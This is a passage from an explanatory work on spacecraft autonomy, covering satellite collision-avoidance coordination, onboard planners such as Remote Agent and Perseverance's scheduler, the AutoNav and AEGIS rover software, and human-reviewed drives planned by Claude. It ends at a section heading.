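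SpaceX and other operators sometimes divide responsibility for avoiding collisions by time. A satellite climbing or descending through Starlink's orbits has to avoid encounters well in advance. Starlink takes over shortly before closest approach, so its satellite can still move if the other one hasn't. SpaceX reports that, outside such agreements, other operators' satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in six months.

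### Missing and misleading flight paths

These arrangements depend on accurate predictions, and SpaceX complains that many operators do not supply them. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reports SpaceX's figures that Starlink encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026 and that only about half of their operators shared flight paths. In six months, SpaceX recorded about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced burn.

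Some of the predicted paths that operators do share are wrong. SpaceX's report describes some that would take a satellite in a stable circular orbit back into the atmosphere, and others with unrealistically small uncertainties. Understated uncertainties are harder to notice. In the earlier example, reporting an uncertainty of 50 metres when the true figure is 200 would make a 1-in-2,500 risk look like 1 in 3 billion. SpaceX has an interest in blaming other operators, but the formula supports its concern about understated uncertainty.

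NASA's collision-avoidance handbook (2026) similarly requires operators of autonomous satellites to include planned burns in the flight paths they share, and to share them in near real time. Satellites must not burn until other operators have had enough notice to check the new path. The handbook calls the objection that flight paths are commercially sensitive "simply not compelling".

The notice needed before a burn depends on how quickly someone can check the planned path. When paths are checked every eight hours, Newman and Hejduk recommend 16 hours' notice in case a satellite's plan misses one round. In 2023, a Starlink satellite at its working altitude typically burned within about five hours of finalising its plan, so an operator relying on the eight-hour service might have learned of a burn only after it happened. To prevent this, Starlink had to plan earlier or the checks had to become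 faster.

### Starling's test with Starlink

NASA and SpaceX tested faster checks with Starling, four small NASA satellites launched in July 2023. Starling also plans its own burns and flies close to one of Starlink's orbital layers. SpaceX built a computer hub on the ground to hold both fleets' planned paths and compare each new one with the rest. The hub had to return results in less than a minute.

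The designers first considered a rule that the hub would accept a new path only if it created no serious risk, but they found that this would penalise careful operators. Suppose satellite A updates its path every hour and satellite B once a day. If a change in air drag puts them on a collision course, A is likely to submit the next update and would therefore have to move.

Under a voluntary system, an operator can claim responsibility for moving its satellite in a risky encounter, refuse it or leave the entry blank. If it claims responsibility, the other operator is expected to hold its path. An operator might refuse because its satellite has no thrusters or has broken down, or because there is too little time to prepare a burn. The other operator then knows that it must act. The system's hub records every response, and licensing agencies can inspect the records later.

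Starling's satellites calculated collision risk and planned avoidance burns themselves, but could carry out a burn only after the hub had checked it, according to Hine, Wickizer and Cannon in *Spacecraft Swarm Missions*. For safety, the plan was to use encounters well below the normal danger threshold, with people monitoring the system and able to stop it. Operators would handle any serious risk manually.

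NASA reported that Starling accepted responsibility through the hub, then planned and made a burn that resolved a close approach with a Starlink satellite. NASA calls the event a "conjunction simulation test" in its account of the mission, revised in March 2026. The test is good evidence that satellites from two operators can exchange plans and assign a burn automatically, but much weaker evidence of how the system would perform with thousands of real encounters, lost messages or operators who disagree.

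Later, the Starling satellites used their star trackers to follow nearby objects and estimate their orbits. NASA says this tracking and new navigation software let the satellites plan avoidance burns on board. Such tracking could reduce their dependence on the ground catalogue, but it cannot reveal another satellite's upcoming burns.

### Is human approval too slow?

SpaceX now uses a similar method on a much larger scale. *Stargaze* describes a system that collects observations from nearly 30,000 star trackers on Starlink satellites and produces new warnings within minutes. In late 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another company's satellite. Five hours before the encounter, the other satellite made an unannounced burn that cut the distance to about 60 metres. The Starlink satellite planned an avoidance burn within an hour of the system detecting the change.

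Once Stargaze had detected the burn, an operator on duty would probably have had time to approve a prepared response, so SpaceX's suggestion that the response might have failed if it had needed human approval seems doubtful for a single encounter. An eight-hour wait for the next comparison would have been a much greater problem. But with more than a thousand burns a day, an operator might have to find the urgent case among hundreds of routine ones, and missed messages had already caused trouble with Aeolus.

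Operators of small fleets can reasonably keep human approval of each burn if they get warnings quickly. For Starlink, such approval would probably become a formality, because reviewers would have little time to question the software. People can control the software more effectively by setting the threshold for a burn, checking samples of past decisions and deciding when to switch the system off.

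Automation also makes it harder to divide responsibility fairly. Hejduk and colleagues point out that if one operator must commit to a burn 24 hours ahead and another can wait until 12, the second can always leave the maneuver to the first. The hub's records would show this pattern, but only a licensing authority could stop it, and rules may differ between countries.

A further concern is that SpaceX runs both the largest fleet and the service other operators may rely on to avoid that fleet. According to SmallSat News (2026), the service grew out of research with the US government's Office of Space Commerce. Newman and Hejduk suggest the office could eventually take over the hub, or a neutral country could host it. Either arrangement would let operators check SpaceX's decisions without depending on SpaceX for the records.

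## Planning activities on board

Starlink's software schedules one kind of manoeuvre, while an activity planner has to fit many different tasks into the same day, such as driving, taking pictures, heating motors and sending data to Earth. Ground teams usually do this planning and send the result as a command sequence. They estimate cautiously how long each task will take and how much energy it will use, because an overrun could drain the battery. When a task finishes early, the spacecraft waits until the next scheduled start time. An onboard planner can use the spare time and energy because it plans from what has actually happened.

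### From goals to a timetable

For each activity, a planner needs an expected duration and the resources the activity will use, such as energy, data storage or the spacecraft's only camera. It also needs the preconditions, which must be true before the activity can start, and the time constraints, such as a latest start or a fixed order. The planner uses each activity's priority to choose which one to keep when two cannot both fit in the plan.

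Suppose a Mars rover can use 100 watt-hours (Wh) of energy today without its battery falling below the minimum level its ground team has set. The team requests three activities.

| Activity | Priority | Predicted energy | Time constraint | Precondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | 1 | 40 Wh | At 15:00, when an orbiter passes overhead | Rover stationary |
| Drive | 2 | 60 Wh | Between 10:00 and 14:00 | Wheel motors warm |
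| Observation | 3 | 30 Wh | Before 16:00, while the light is good | Rover stationary |

The planner schedules the transmission first, at its only possible time. It then schedules the drive from 10:00 to a predicted finish at 12:00. Together they use all 100 Wh. The observation would raise the total to 130 Wh, so the planner drops it. A ground team writing a fixed sequence would make the same choice.

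The ground turns out to be firm, and the drive ends at 11:00 after using only 30 Wh. The planner then recalculates the energy available. The rover has 70 Wh left and must keep 40 Wh for the transmission, which leaves exactly the 30 Wh needed for the observation. The rover is stationary and the light is good, so the planner restores the observation at 11:00. Under a fixed sequence, the rover would have sat idle until its 15:00 transmission and finished the day with 30 Wh unused.

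Energy that the fixed sequence leaves unused may not be lost, because a battery can store it for the next day. But a nearly full battery has little room for it, and the observation may no longer be possible by then.

If the camera needs 10 Wh of heating first, the observation uses 40 Wh and no longer fits. Replanning also has to handle activities that use more energy than expected. If the rover meets soft sand and the drive is on course to use 80 Wh, the software has to stop it at 60 Wh to leave enough energy for the transmission.

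### How long to search for a plan

A planner that makes one choice at a time and never revises it can block a later activity unnecessarily. Suppose two activities both use the rover's arm. The more important one could run in the morning or the afternoon, and the other only in the morning. If the planner puts the important one in the first free slot, in the morning, the other won't fit. A planner that backtracks would return to its first choice, move that activity to the afternoon and fit in both.

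Backtracking can take a long time, because even ten activities have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, explains that the planner on NASA's Perseverance rover does not move activities it has already placed, which limits the computing time. The ground team knows the order in which the planner places activities and can take it into account. Chien's team also proved that every run of the planner must end, by showing that each part of the calculation has limited input.

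According to JPL (2025), Perseverance's computer runs about 133 million instructions per second, roughly a fiftieth of a modern phone's speed, and the planner shares it with other critical software. The full planner therefore runs only after certain events, such as an activity failing or ending early, or when a timer expires. A simple program adjusts start times once a second.

### Remote Agent's goals and simulated faults

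Perseverance's ground team lists the activities it wants. Remote Agent, the software that controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 for parts of a week in May 1999, could work out the activities itself from goals. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that the flight test used only two standing goals, which were to spend an hour a day on navigation and to run the ion engine for up to 12 hours.

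The planner expanded these goals using a model of the spacecraft. AutoNav supplied a list of asteroids to photograph for navigation, and the planner added a turn before each picture to point the camera at the asteroid. Under the model's rules for the engine, thrusting had to come between two periods of standby, the spacecraft had to hold a constant direction throughout, and 2,416 watts had to be available. A finished plan contained 15 to 25 activities and about 100 constraints. It gave ranges for start and finish times, so a small delay did not invalidate it. The planner backtracked, and it took 50 to 90 minutes to produce each plan.

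A second program, the executive, broke each activity down into commands and checked that they worked. A third, Livingstone, diagnosed faults by comparing sensor readings with its model's predictions. If a device did not respond, the executive first tried a quick repair suggested by Livingstone, such as a reset. If that failed, the executive abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft in a standby state and requested a new plan that worked around the fault. JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* explains that for more serious problems, the software would stop trying to fix the problem and wait for help from Earth.

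Engineers could not count on a real fault during the test, so they fed the software false readings to simulate three.

| Simulated fault | Intended response |
|---|---|
| The camera's power switch sticks on | Try repeatedly to switch it off, then make a new plan with the camera left on |
| A device stops communicating over the data bus | Reset the device's link |
| A thruster valve sticks closed | Change to a control mode that does not need that thruster |

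In the third case, Livingstone narrowed the fault down to two valves but could not identify which had stuck. The same change of control mode worked for either, so identifying the stuck valve was unnecessary.

The spacecraft's ordinary fault protection stayed on. Engineers set Remote Agent to respond to faults slightly sooner than fault protection would. If Remote Agent failed to fix a fault in time, fault protection would end the experiment and take over. Ground operators could also shut Remote Agent off with a single command.

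### The bug that left the engine running

The test began at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May. Almost immediately, telemetry showed the planner searching in a different order than it had on the ground. This worried the engineers, but the planner still produced a correct plan. They later found that the spacecraft's file of asteroid targets differed from the file in their ground simulator, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem.

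The software then handled the stuck camera switch and made its new plan. At about 7 a.m. the next day, controllers noticed that it had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, trace the problem to two parts of the executive that ran at the same time. Programmers had left out code that would have stopped one part from interrupting the other at a critical moment. Events happened in an unlucky order that led to a deadlock, in which each part waited for a signal from the other and neither could continue. The deadlock had not happened in thousands of opportunities on the ground.

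The spacecraft was healthy, so controllers used Remote Agent's low-level commands to collect more information and then stopped the experiment, which had met about 70% of its objectives. Engineers found the missing code by late afternoon and wrote a patch. Overnight, in about ten hours, they designed and tested a six-hour experiment to cover the remaining 30%.

Deep Space 1's managers accepted the new experiment but refused the patch because it had not been tested enough. This was sensible because the bug was very unlikely to recur in six hours, the engineers had a procedure ready in case it did, and a hurried patch might have introduced a worse bug.

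The second run took place on Friday 21 May. A message about the state of the ion engine got lost between the flight software and Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's estimate of that state was wrong. The error was harmless, and Remote Agent completed the run, by which point it had met all its objectives.

JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* presented the week as proof that the software could diagnose "its own problems". The software had diagnosed simulated hardware faults, but people found the deadlock. Meeting every objective is also a modest result, because the objectives tested whether each function worked, not how reliably, and the two runs together lasted little more than a day.

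The deadlock is better evidence about testing. Before the flight, researchers used a model checker on an early version of the executive and found five errors in how its parallel parts interacted. The developers agreed that ordinary tests would have missed them. A similar check of the final code might have found the deadlock.

### Why Remote Agent's role shrank

Remote Agent began with a much larger role. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes a prototype that in October 1995 controlled a simulated spacecraft arriving at Saturn. It planned the engine burn and replanned after failures without help from the ground.

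| Date | Remote Agent's role |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | Full control of a simulated arrival at Saturn |
| December 1995 | Part of Deep Space 1's main flight software |
| April 1997 | An experiment of up to six days during cruise |
| March 1999 | An experiment of two days |
| 21 May 1999 | A final run of six hours |

The largest cut came in March 1997, when the project overhauled its flight software and based the new version on Mars Pathfinder's. Pathfinder was already in flight and Deep Space 1 was due to launch the following year, so the project probably saw proven software as the safer choice. Remote Agent's developers also had to minimize their contact with the flight team. They first ran Remote Agent with the actual flight software on a realistic simulator in November 1998, a month after launch.

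The later cuts protected the spacecraft's other work. Managers did not want the software to switch the camera off, because that would affect its temperature. They also limited thrusting to 12 hours so that Deep Space 1 would stay on course for the asteroid Braille in July. On 6 May, the spacecraft entered safe mode because of an unrelated anomaly. Recovery took a week, and managers reclaimed another week to prepare for Braille. They skipped a planned 12-hour trial, in which Remote Agent would only have carried out a plan made on the ground, and went straight to the two-day test.

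### Why it did not become standard

Bernard and colleagues expected other missions to adopt Remote Agent, but it did not become standard, and their account helps explain why. Testing was the largest difficulty. When the experiment shrank from six days to two, the gaps between activities disappeared and the planner had to backtrack more. In some tests it could not find a plan in the time allowed.

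A fault could require a new plan at any second of the two days, which gave 172,800 possible start times. Engineers could not test them all, so they identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around those moments. They concluded that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of start times, or roughly 14 minutes out of the two days. That failure rate was acceptable for an experiment with people watching, but would be harder to accept on a mission that depended on the planner.

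Even a small change to the spacecraft model required laborious new tests, so the team sometimes restricted what Remote Agent would have to do instead of correcting the model. Only one or two people could write its goals, a task the report calls a "black art". The whole effort cost $8 million, and the developers had to rewrite the software in other programming languages for later use. A new mission would have had to pay for its own models and tests, and Remote Agent's test, which lasted little more than a day, was too short to measure the savings the mission would get in return.

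Bad luck probably also played a part. In 2001 NASA cancelled X-34, an experimental rocket plane that was one of the vehicles due to carry Remote Agent technology. Automated planning instead came into regular use in ground operations for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on Mars in 2004. Their teams could inspect and change a computer-made plan before sending it.

### The Autonomous Sciencecraft

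JPL developed the Autonomous Sciencecraft software for Earth Observing-1, a NASA imaging satellite launched in 2000. The software was in regular use from 2004 until NASA retired the satellite in 2017, a much longer trial of onboard planning than Remote Agent had.

The software examined images on board for signs of events such as volcanic eruptions, floods and melting ice. If it found one, its planner could replace a less important observation with another look at the same place on a later orbit. Without the software, a ground team would first have had to receive the image, notice the event and write new commands. The software also took over much of the routine scheduling, which the developers estimated saved more than $1 million a year in operating costs.

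The satellite's original flight software, the planner and the program that carried out the plans each checked for unsafe actions, so a mistake in one model was less likely to cause harm. Controllers could also turn the autonomous software off. The risks were low because the satellite had already completed its main mission and a missed picture usually meant waiting for a later pass. The satellite's record is therefore weaker evidence that a new and expensive mission should depend on onboard planning, though it is strong evidence that such planning can be useful for years.

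### Perseverance's planner

Perseverance's onboard planner took over the rover's schedule in October 2023, more than two years after landing. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had managed more than 700 sols (Martian days) and over 12,000 activities. It revised the schedule 16 times a day on average.

Much of the planner's work is managing heat and sleep. Whenever Perseverance's main computer is on, the rover uses energy faster than its nuclear generator supplies it, so it has to sleep at times during the day. Its motors and some instruments must be warm before use, and heating them takes longer in the morning cold. The planner chooses when to wake the rover and when to start heating. It can also schedule activities that use the same part of the rover together so that they share the heat.

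The mission introduced the planner in stages (Waldram, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*). In the first stage, activities could start earlier or later and take more or less time, but their order stayed fixed. In the second, the planner could also change the order within limits and, if time and energy allowed, add optional activities that the ground team had listed. The team left several features switched off, including one that chooses between different versions of an activity, because the benefit did not justify the effort of testing and supporting them.

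Before the planner entered service, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* forecast that it could cut energy use by up to 20% and complete some science campaigns in 25% fewer days. The published flight results measure optional activities instead. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of these activities ran successfully and added about 7.7% to the number of activities. Many of the additions were atmospheric observations, so the count does not show how much the mission's main scientific work gained.

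Chien considers it more valuable that the rover can end a day with more charge, because the team can then avoid a later day of recharging and finish multi-step work, such as drilling a sample, sooner. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, also credit the planner with saving energy for driving and sampling. The size of this effect is hard to establish because no second rover covered the same ground with fixed sequences.

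Some of the saved energy still goes to waste. Waldram explains that the ground team's model predicts a lower battery charge than the rover actually reaches, so the team requests too little work. When the battery is nearly full, the planner keeps the computer on to prevent overcharging, which uses up part of the saved energy. More optional activities and a more accurate model would both help.

The planner has been reliable so far. By early 2025, the new system accounted for 25 of the 159 anomaly reports the mission had filed since October 2023. Most of the 25 concerned problems that engineers caught on the ground, and none forced the team to return to fixed sequences. The planner was in control in July 2024, when Perseverance collected a rock sample that may preserve signs of ancient microbial life.

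### What each planner could change

All three systems could change a schedule without asking the ground, but they differed in how much of the work they could choose.

| | Remote Agent | Autonomous Sciencecraft | Perseverance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ground supplies | Goals | Observation requests and priorities | Activities, with limits on each |
| The software may add | Any activity in its model that a goal requires | New images of events it detects | Heating, waking and listed optional activities |
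| The software may drop | Low-priority goals that do not fit | Less important observations | Activities that do not fit the limits |
| After a fault | It diagnoses, repairs and replans | The satellite's own fault protection responds | It reschedules after a failed activity; separate fault protection handles the rest |

Remote Agent had the most freedom but was used for the shortest time, though its test was always meant to be brief. Perseverance's planner has much less freedom over what the rover does, but it controls a far more valuable spacecraft every day. Waldram reports that its developers told scientists that the software would adjust the times, while "YOU control the content". This division means the rover can miss some opportunities, because its planner cannot add an observation of an unexpected dust storm, as the Autonomous Sciencecraft could for an eruption. But scientists can know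 in advance everything the rover might do that day, even if they don't know exactly when.

### The price in predictability

The ground team knows every command in a fixed sequence, and when it will run, before the spacecraft acts. With a planner, the number of ways the day could go grows quickly as activities are added. If each of ten activities can end early, end on time, run late or fail, a single plan has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible outcomes. Simulating them all at one a minute would take two years.

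Unpredictable timing can affect the science as well as safety. Waldram quotes a scientist who was delighted that the planner had filmed dust devils two hours earlier than expected, at a better time of day. The same shift could spoil an observation that depends on the angle of the Sun. Scientists can prevent this by setting a narrow time window, but each one gives the planner fewer ways to save energy.

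A planner also removes the idle time that used to absorb delays. Suppose a rover has to take pictures and then start driving by 13:00. A cautious fixed sequence would leave a gap between the two activities. A planner might schedule them back to back, so if the pictures ran late, the drive could miss its latest start time and be cancelled. Chien's solution is to set a firm cut-off time for the pictures, so that the rover skips the last few if necessary to start the drive on time.

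The developers could not test every outcome on Perseverance, so they mainly tested each function separately. They also converted hundreds of plans that had already run on Mars into the new format. Remote Agent's developers had similarly argued that confidence in a complex system can come from confidence in its parts. Remote Agent's deadlock shows the weakness of that argument, since each part could work correctly until two of them ran in an unlucky order. Real plans and staged trials on the rover help test for such interactions but cannot rule them out.

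Another answer is to run the same scheduling method on the ground. Perseverance's team can use a ground copy of the scheduler to predict how the rover will respond to a plan and later to reconstruct what it did. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes a tool called Crosscheck, which shows why the scheduler left out a particular activity. How well such tools work depends on the information the ground team gives them. Deep Space 1's engineers had an exact copy of Remote Agent's planner, but a different list of asteroids alone made its search differ from the one on the spacecraft.

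Fixed sequences are less predictable than they seem, because timed commands run even when they no longer make sense. If a drive stops short of a rock, an onboard planner can skip the picture of it. Because a rover's surroundings often upset the plan, predicting which activities will succeed is usually more useful than predicting exactly when each will start.

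## Driving and choosing targets on Mars

Perseverance's activity planner can decide when a drive starts, but people on Earth choose the destination and mark areas the rover must avoid. A program called AutoNav finds a path between the points they set. (Deep Space 1's navigation software was a different program with the same name.) Once the rover has stopped, another program, AEGIS, can choose a rock for the rover's laser instrument to target.

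Ground teams usually send commands to Mars once a sol. After a drive, they cannot choose a rock at the new location until pictures arrive, so the rover may wait until the next sol for instructions. Onboard software lets the rover choose targets during those hours and drive beyond the terrain that people have seen up close.

### How people and software divide a drive

Scientists and rover planners, the engineers who prepare the drives, first draw a long-range route on pictures taken from orbit, in which each pixel covers 30 to 60 centimetres. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team planned a route to an ancient river delta in 2022. The direct route was 2.4 kilometres long and crossed a field of sand ripples and rocky outcrops. The team chose a 4.8-kilometre route around the field because AutoNav could cover 200 to 250 metres a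 sol there. The rover finished in 24 drives, while the direct route would have taken 48 drives at 50 metres a sol.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Destination and general route | Scientists and rover planners |
| Path for up to the first 30 metres | Rover planners, using pictures from the rover's current position |
| Waypoints, about 120 metres apart or closer | Rover planners |
| Keep-out zones and limits on tilt and wheel slip | Rover planners and other engineers |
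| Path between waypoints | AutoNav |
| Stopping when the rover exceeds a limit or has no safe path | Onboard software |

Rover planners have to mark the keep-out zones because AutoNav analyses only the shape of the ground. It can detect a boulder but may judge a patch of loose sand safe to drive on. NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in loose sand in 2009 and never got out. Planners also mark scientific targets and sample tubes that the rover should not drive over.

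Keep-out zones become harder to obey as a drive gets longer, because the rover's estimate of its position gets worse. If a safe corridor is 20 metres wide and the rover's position is uncertain by more than 10 metres in each direction, no path is certain to stay inside it. Perseverance had a similar problem on its trip to the delta. After driving 470 metres over a weekend, it reached a gap between two craters that the planners had marked as keep-out zones. AutoNav could not guarantee that any path would avoid both, so the rover stopped. The planners had expected this and accepted the lost driving time.

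Until 2026, people had to correct the rover's estimate of its position by comparing its pictures with orbital maps. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance first did this itself during operations on 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre drive. The program runs on a fast commercial processor with faulty memory, so the rover accepts a position only when two runs agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. The first attempt failed, and the next two gave identical positions. With this correction, the rover could drive kilometres on a single plan.

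### How AutoNav picks a path

Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation*, describe the version of AutoNav that JPL prepared for Perseverance before landing. It repeats the same steps throughout a drive:

1. Two cameras side by side photograph the ground. The software matches points between the pictures and calculates their distance from the small differences in position. It stores the results as a height map, a grid with an average height for each cell.
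2. A second, coarser map gives each area a cost based on its tilt, its roughness and the time needed to cross it. Steep ground and keep-out zones have an infinite cost. Ground the cameras have not yet seen costs more than flat ground, but the rover may still head towards it.
3. The software lists possible paths. Perseverance cannot steer while it is moving, so each path consists of a turn on the spot, or no turn, followed by two 3-metre arcs. With 14 choices for the turn and 11 for each arc, there are 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths.
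4. It ranks these paths by their cost, including the estimated cost of continuing from the end of each path to the goal.
5. Starting with the cheapest, it checks whether the rover would fit safely over the ground at regular intervals along the path.
6. The rover drives only the first metre of the best safe path, or makes up to 30 degrees of its first turn, before the software plans again with new pictures.

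The check in step 5 finds the highest and lowest ground that each wheel might touch, then uses these heights to calculate the worst possible tilt, suspension angles and clearance under the rover's body. Otsu, Ghosh and Matheron designed these limits to be conservative (*Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, 2018), so the software may reject a safe path but should not approve one where the rover would hit a rock on its map.

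Ranking the paths before checking them saves a lot of time. Each check takes 10 to 20 milliseconds on the rover's computer, and checking every path would require more than 22,000 checks, which would take over three minutes. At its top speed of 4.2 centimetres a second, Perseverance drives a metre in 24 seconds. If AutoNav finds a safe path before the rover finishes its current metre, the rover can continue without stopping. In simulations of difficult terrain, about a fifth of planning cycles exceeded the time allowed because the software had to reject many paths before finding a safe one.

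### What "more than 90%" means

On 11 October 2026, Perseverance broke Opportunity's record for the distance driven on another world. It had driven more than 90% of its 45.22 kilometres with AutoNav, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). Curiosity's share was 6.2%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).

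| Rover | Landed | Share of distance driven autonomously | Pause at each autonomous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit and Opportunity | 2004 | about 5% | about 2 minutes |
| Curiosity | 2012 | 6.2% | about 2 minutes |
| Perseverance | 2021 | more than 90% | usually none, unless steering |

The 90% figure appears to include drives on which AutoNav did not choose the path. Maimone and colleagues break down the first 42.3 kilometres, up to December 2025, by driving mode. AutoNav steered around obstacles for 75% of that distance. For another 23%, the rover followed a path sent from Earth, and for much of that portion the software probably mapped the ground without steering. The 75% figure better measures how much steering people have delegated, and it is still about 12 times Curiosity's share.

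Better software and faster computers explain much of the difference in how much Curiosity and Perseverance drive themselves. Curiosity's team also avoided autonomous driving because of wheel damage and its sampling priorities, while Perseverance's team has chosen routes that suit AutoNav. Perseverance's shorter pauses are clearer evidence of technical progress. Autonomous driving could make earlier rovers four to ten times slower overall, whereas Perseverance drives itself about as fast as it follows a path sent from Earth. On 19 June 2025 it drove 411.7 metres, a record for one sol, with AutoNav steering for 403 of them.

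### When people change the limits

AutoNav's original tilt limit was 16 degrees, because a test version of Curiosity had climbed poorly in pure sand. The limit caused little trouble on the crater floor, but for two months in spring 2024, steeper slopes and denser rocks prevented any AutoNav driving. Engineers used simulations to show that they could relax the limits, and Perseverance then climbed slopes of more than 20 degrees with AutoNav.

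Wheel slip is harder to predict from pictures. The rover measures it with visual odometry, which tracks features between successive images to work out how far the rover has really moved:

slip = 1 − (distance moved / distance the wheels rolled)

In autumn 2024, the team sent Perseverance up a slope that looked like ground both it and Curiosity had crossed easily. The soil was so loose that many drives stopped early, even with a higher slip limit. At 94% slip, the rover moves only 6 centimetres for every metre its wheels roll. Rover planners noticed rocks showing through on the northern side, where the wheels might grip better. The rover reached that side by driving backwards and across the slope.

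Near the top, the ground was so featureless that visual odometry had nothing to track, and two drives stopped. For the next drive, the planners switched off the response to these failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew from the rover's mechanical design that it could free itself even if its wheels rolled 20 metres without moving it forward. The ground had also proved firm. AutoNav's map of heights and slopes included neither fact.

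### How AEGIS picks a rock

AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) chooses targets for Perseverance's SuperCam, which fires a laser at a rock a few metres away and identifies its chemical elements from the glow. Each shot samples a spot 1 to 2 millimetres wide, so the aim must be precise. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes how scientists set the criteria for targets before the drive, such as size, brightness, shape and distance. The usual settings favour pale bedrock.

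When the rover stops, its navigation cameras photograph the area. The software finds edges in the picture and joins them into outlines of possible rocks. It discards any that are too small, too far away or unsafe to target, then ranks the rest against the scientists' criteria. If it found a pale slab, a dark boulder and a pale pebble, it would discard the pebble, because SuperCam's laser needs room for several shots, and would probably rank the slab first. SuperCam would then aim at the centre of the slab.

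A badly aimed laser could damage the rover, and pointing SuperCam too close to the Sun could damage the instrument. AEGIS therefore rejects targets in unsafe directions and cancels a measurement if the wheels or arm have moved since it chose the target. The rover's main flight software separately checks every command, and no AEGIS command on Perseverance has triggered that protection.

The best accuracy figures come from Curiosity, which has used AEGIS regularly since 2016. In 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, AEGIS chose the material that scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, according to *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017). Blind aiming, without analysing the scene, would have succeeded about 24% of the time. JPL reports a success rate of more than 86% over roughly four years, compared with less than 20% for blind aiming. AEGIS is therefore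 good at finding the kind of material scientists ask for, but these figures don't show whether it would choose the same rock as a geologist.

The AEGIS software can fail when the scene does not suit its settings. If there is little bedrock, it sometimes outlines a patch of soil and targets that. Once, with the Sun in the picture, it found no usable target. Both failures do little harm, since even a soil measurement has some scientific use. During an 83-sol drive campaign in 2024, AEGIS chose 56 of SuperCam's 112 rock and soil targets. By 11 May 2026, it had chosen 293 targets on Perseverance and 596 on Curiosity.

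### Two drives planned by Claude

In December 2025, JPL engineers tried using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to set the waypoints for two Perseverance drives, a part of route planning that people on Earth normally do. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude ran on Earth, and engineers reviewed its plans before sending any commands to the rover.

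Claude used high-resolution images from the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then planned a route around the hazards. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that engineers first gave the model data and lessons from years of rover driving. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover team's programming language.

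The engineers ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a simulated copy of the rover that the team also uses to check ordinary drives. They checked more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands would work with the flight software and to predict the rover's position and any hazards on its route. A simulation like this can catch a faulty command or a turn towards a known rock, but it is less useful against hazards missing from its model of the ground, such as the loose soil that had stopped Perseverance in 2024.

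The rover planners also had pictures from the rover that Claude had not seen. These showed more clearly the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, and the planners divided the route there into more precise steps. Anthropic describes the changes as minor, but they show why a reviewer needs information that the route's author lacked. JPL's description of a route made "without the input of human route planners" also needs qualifying, because planners revised part of it.

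During the drives, AutoNav still examined the ground and chose the path between waypoints. NASA's map of the second drive shows seven waypoints and an actual path that closely follows the planned one. This suggests that the route was good and that AutoNav rarely had to depart from it. The drive was therefore a weak test of whether the rover could cope with a bad route from Claude.

The engineers estimate that using Claude this way could halve route-planning time. Two drives are too few to confirm this, especially with engineers giving a first trial extra attention. A better test would have Claude and human planners prepare routes for the same ground, then compare the total time, including review, and the number of corrections. Saving time would help even if people kept full authority over the route, because more than half of Perseverance's robotic operations team left in the period ending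 in December 2025, and budget cuts limited JPL to replacing only 40% of them.

### Why people still choose where to drill

AEGIS and AutoNav took over decisions that usually have a safe fallback. A poor laser target wastes one measurement, and a rover that can't find a safe path can stop and wait. The benefits are also large. Perseverance made its 5-kilometre trip to the delta in 24 sols of driving. At the 30 metres a sol that planners typically direct from nearby pictures, the trip would have taken nearly 170. Both programs also had a track record in less important roles. Earlier rovers used autonomous driving mostly to add a few tens of metres to a drive planned by people, and AEGIS chose targets for a camera on Opportunity before it aimed a laser.

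Touching a rock is riskier and depends more on judgement. On 24 March 2025, scientists wanted to grind a patch of a rock that was more uneven than the drill's guidelines allowed. The team accepted the risk because the rock was so interesting, but the drill slipped and made no usable patch. In July, engineers expected a small rock to rotate under the drill, but judged that this could only interrupt the work, not damage the rover. The rock moved, but the drill still made a patch good enough to study. Software might have predicted both problems, but people had to decide how much risk each rock was worth.

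A core sample also uses up one of the rover's tubes, and only eight were left in spring 2025. The team has since developed a way to empty an unsealed tube if it finds a better rock. This makes a poor choice easier to reverse, but it doesn't recover the lost time or undo the wear on the drill.

Software already controls much of the physical work after people choose the spot. The arm can move a sensor towards a rock until a switch detects contact, and drilling stops if the forces exceed their limits. The case for the next step, letting software choose the spot too, is fairly weak on Mars, where people can usually look at a rock and send new commands the next sol. It would be stronger in the outer solar system, where Abcouwer and colleagues expect that rovers may have to work for several Earth days without human input.

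## Interpreting anomalies: why ground teams still do it

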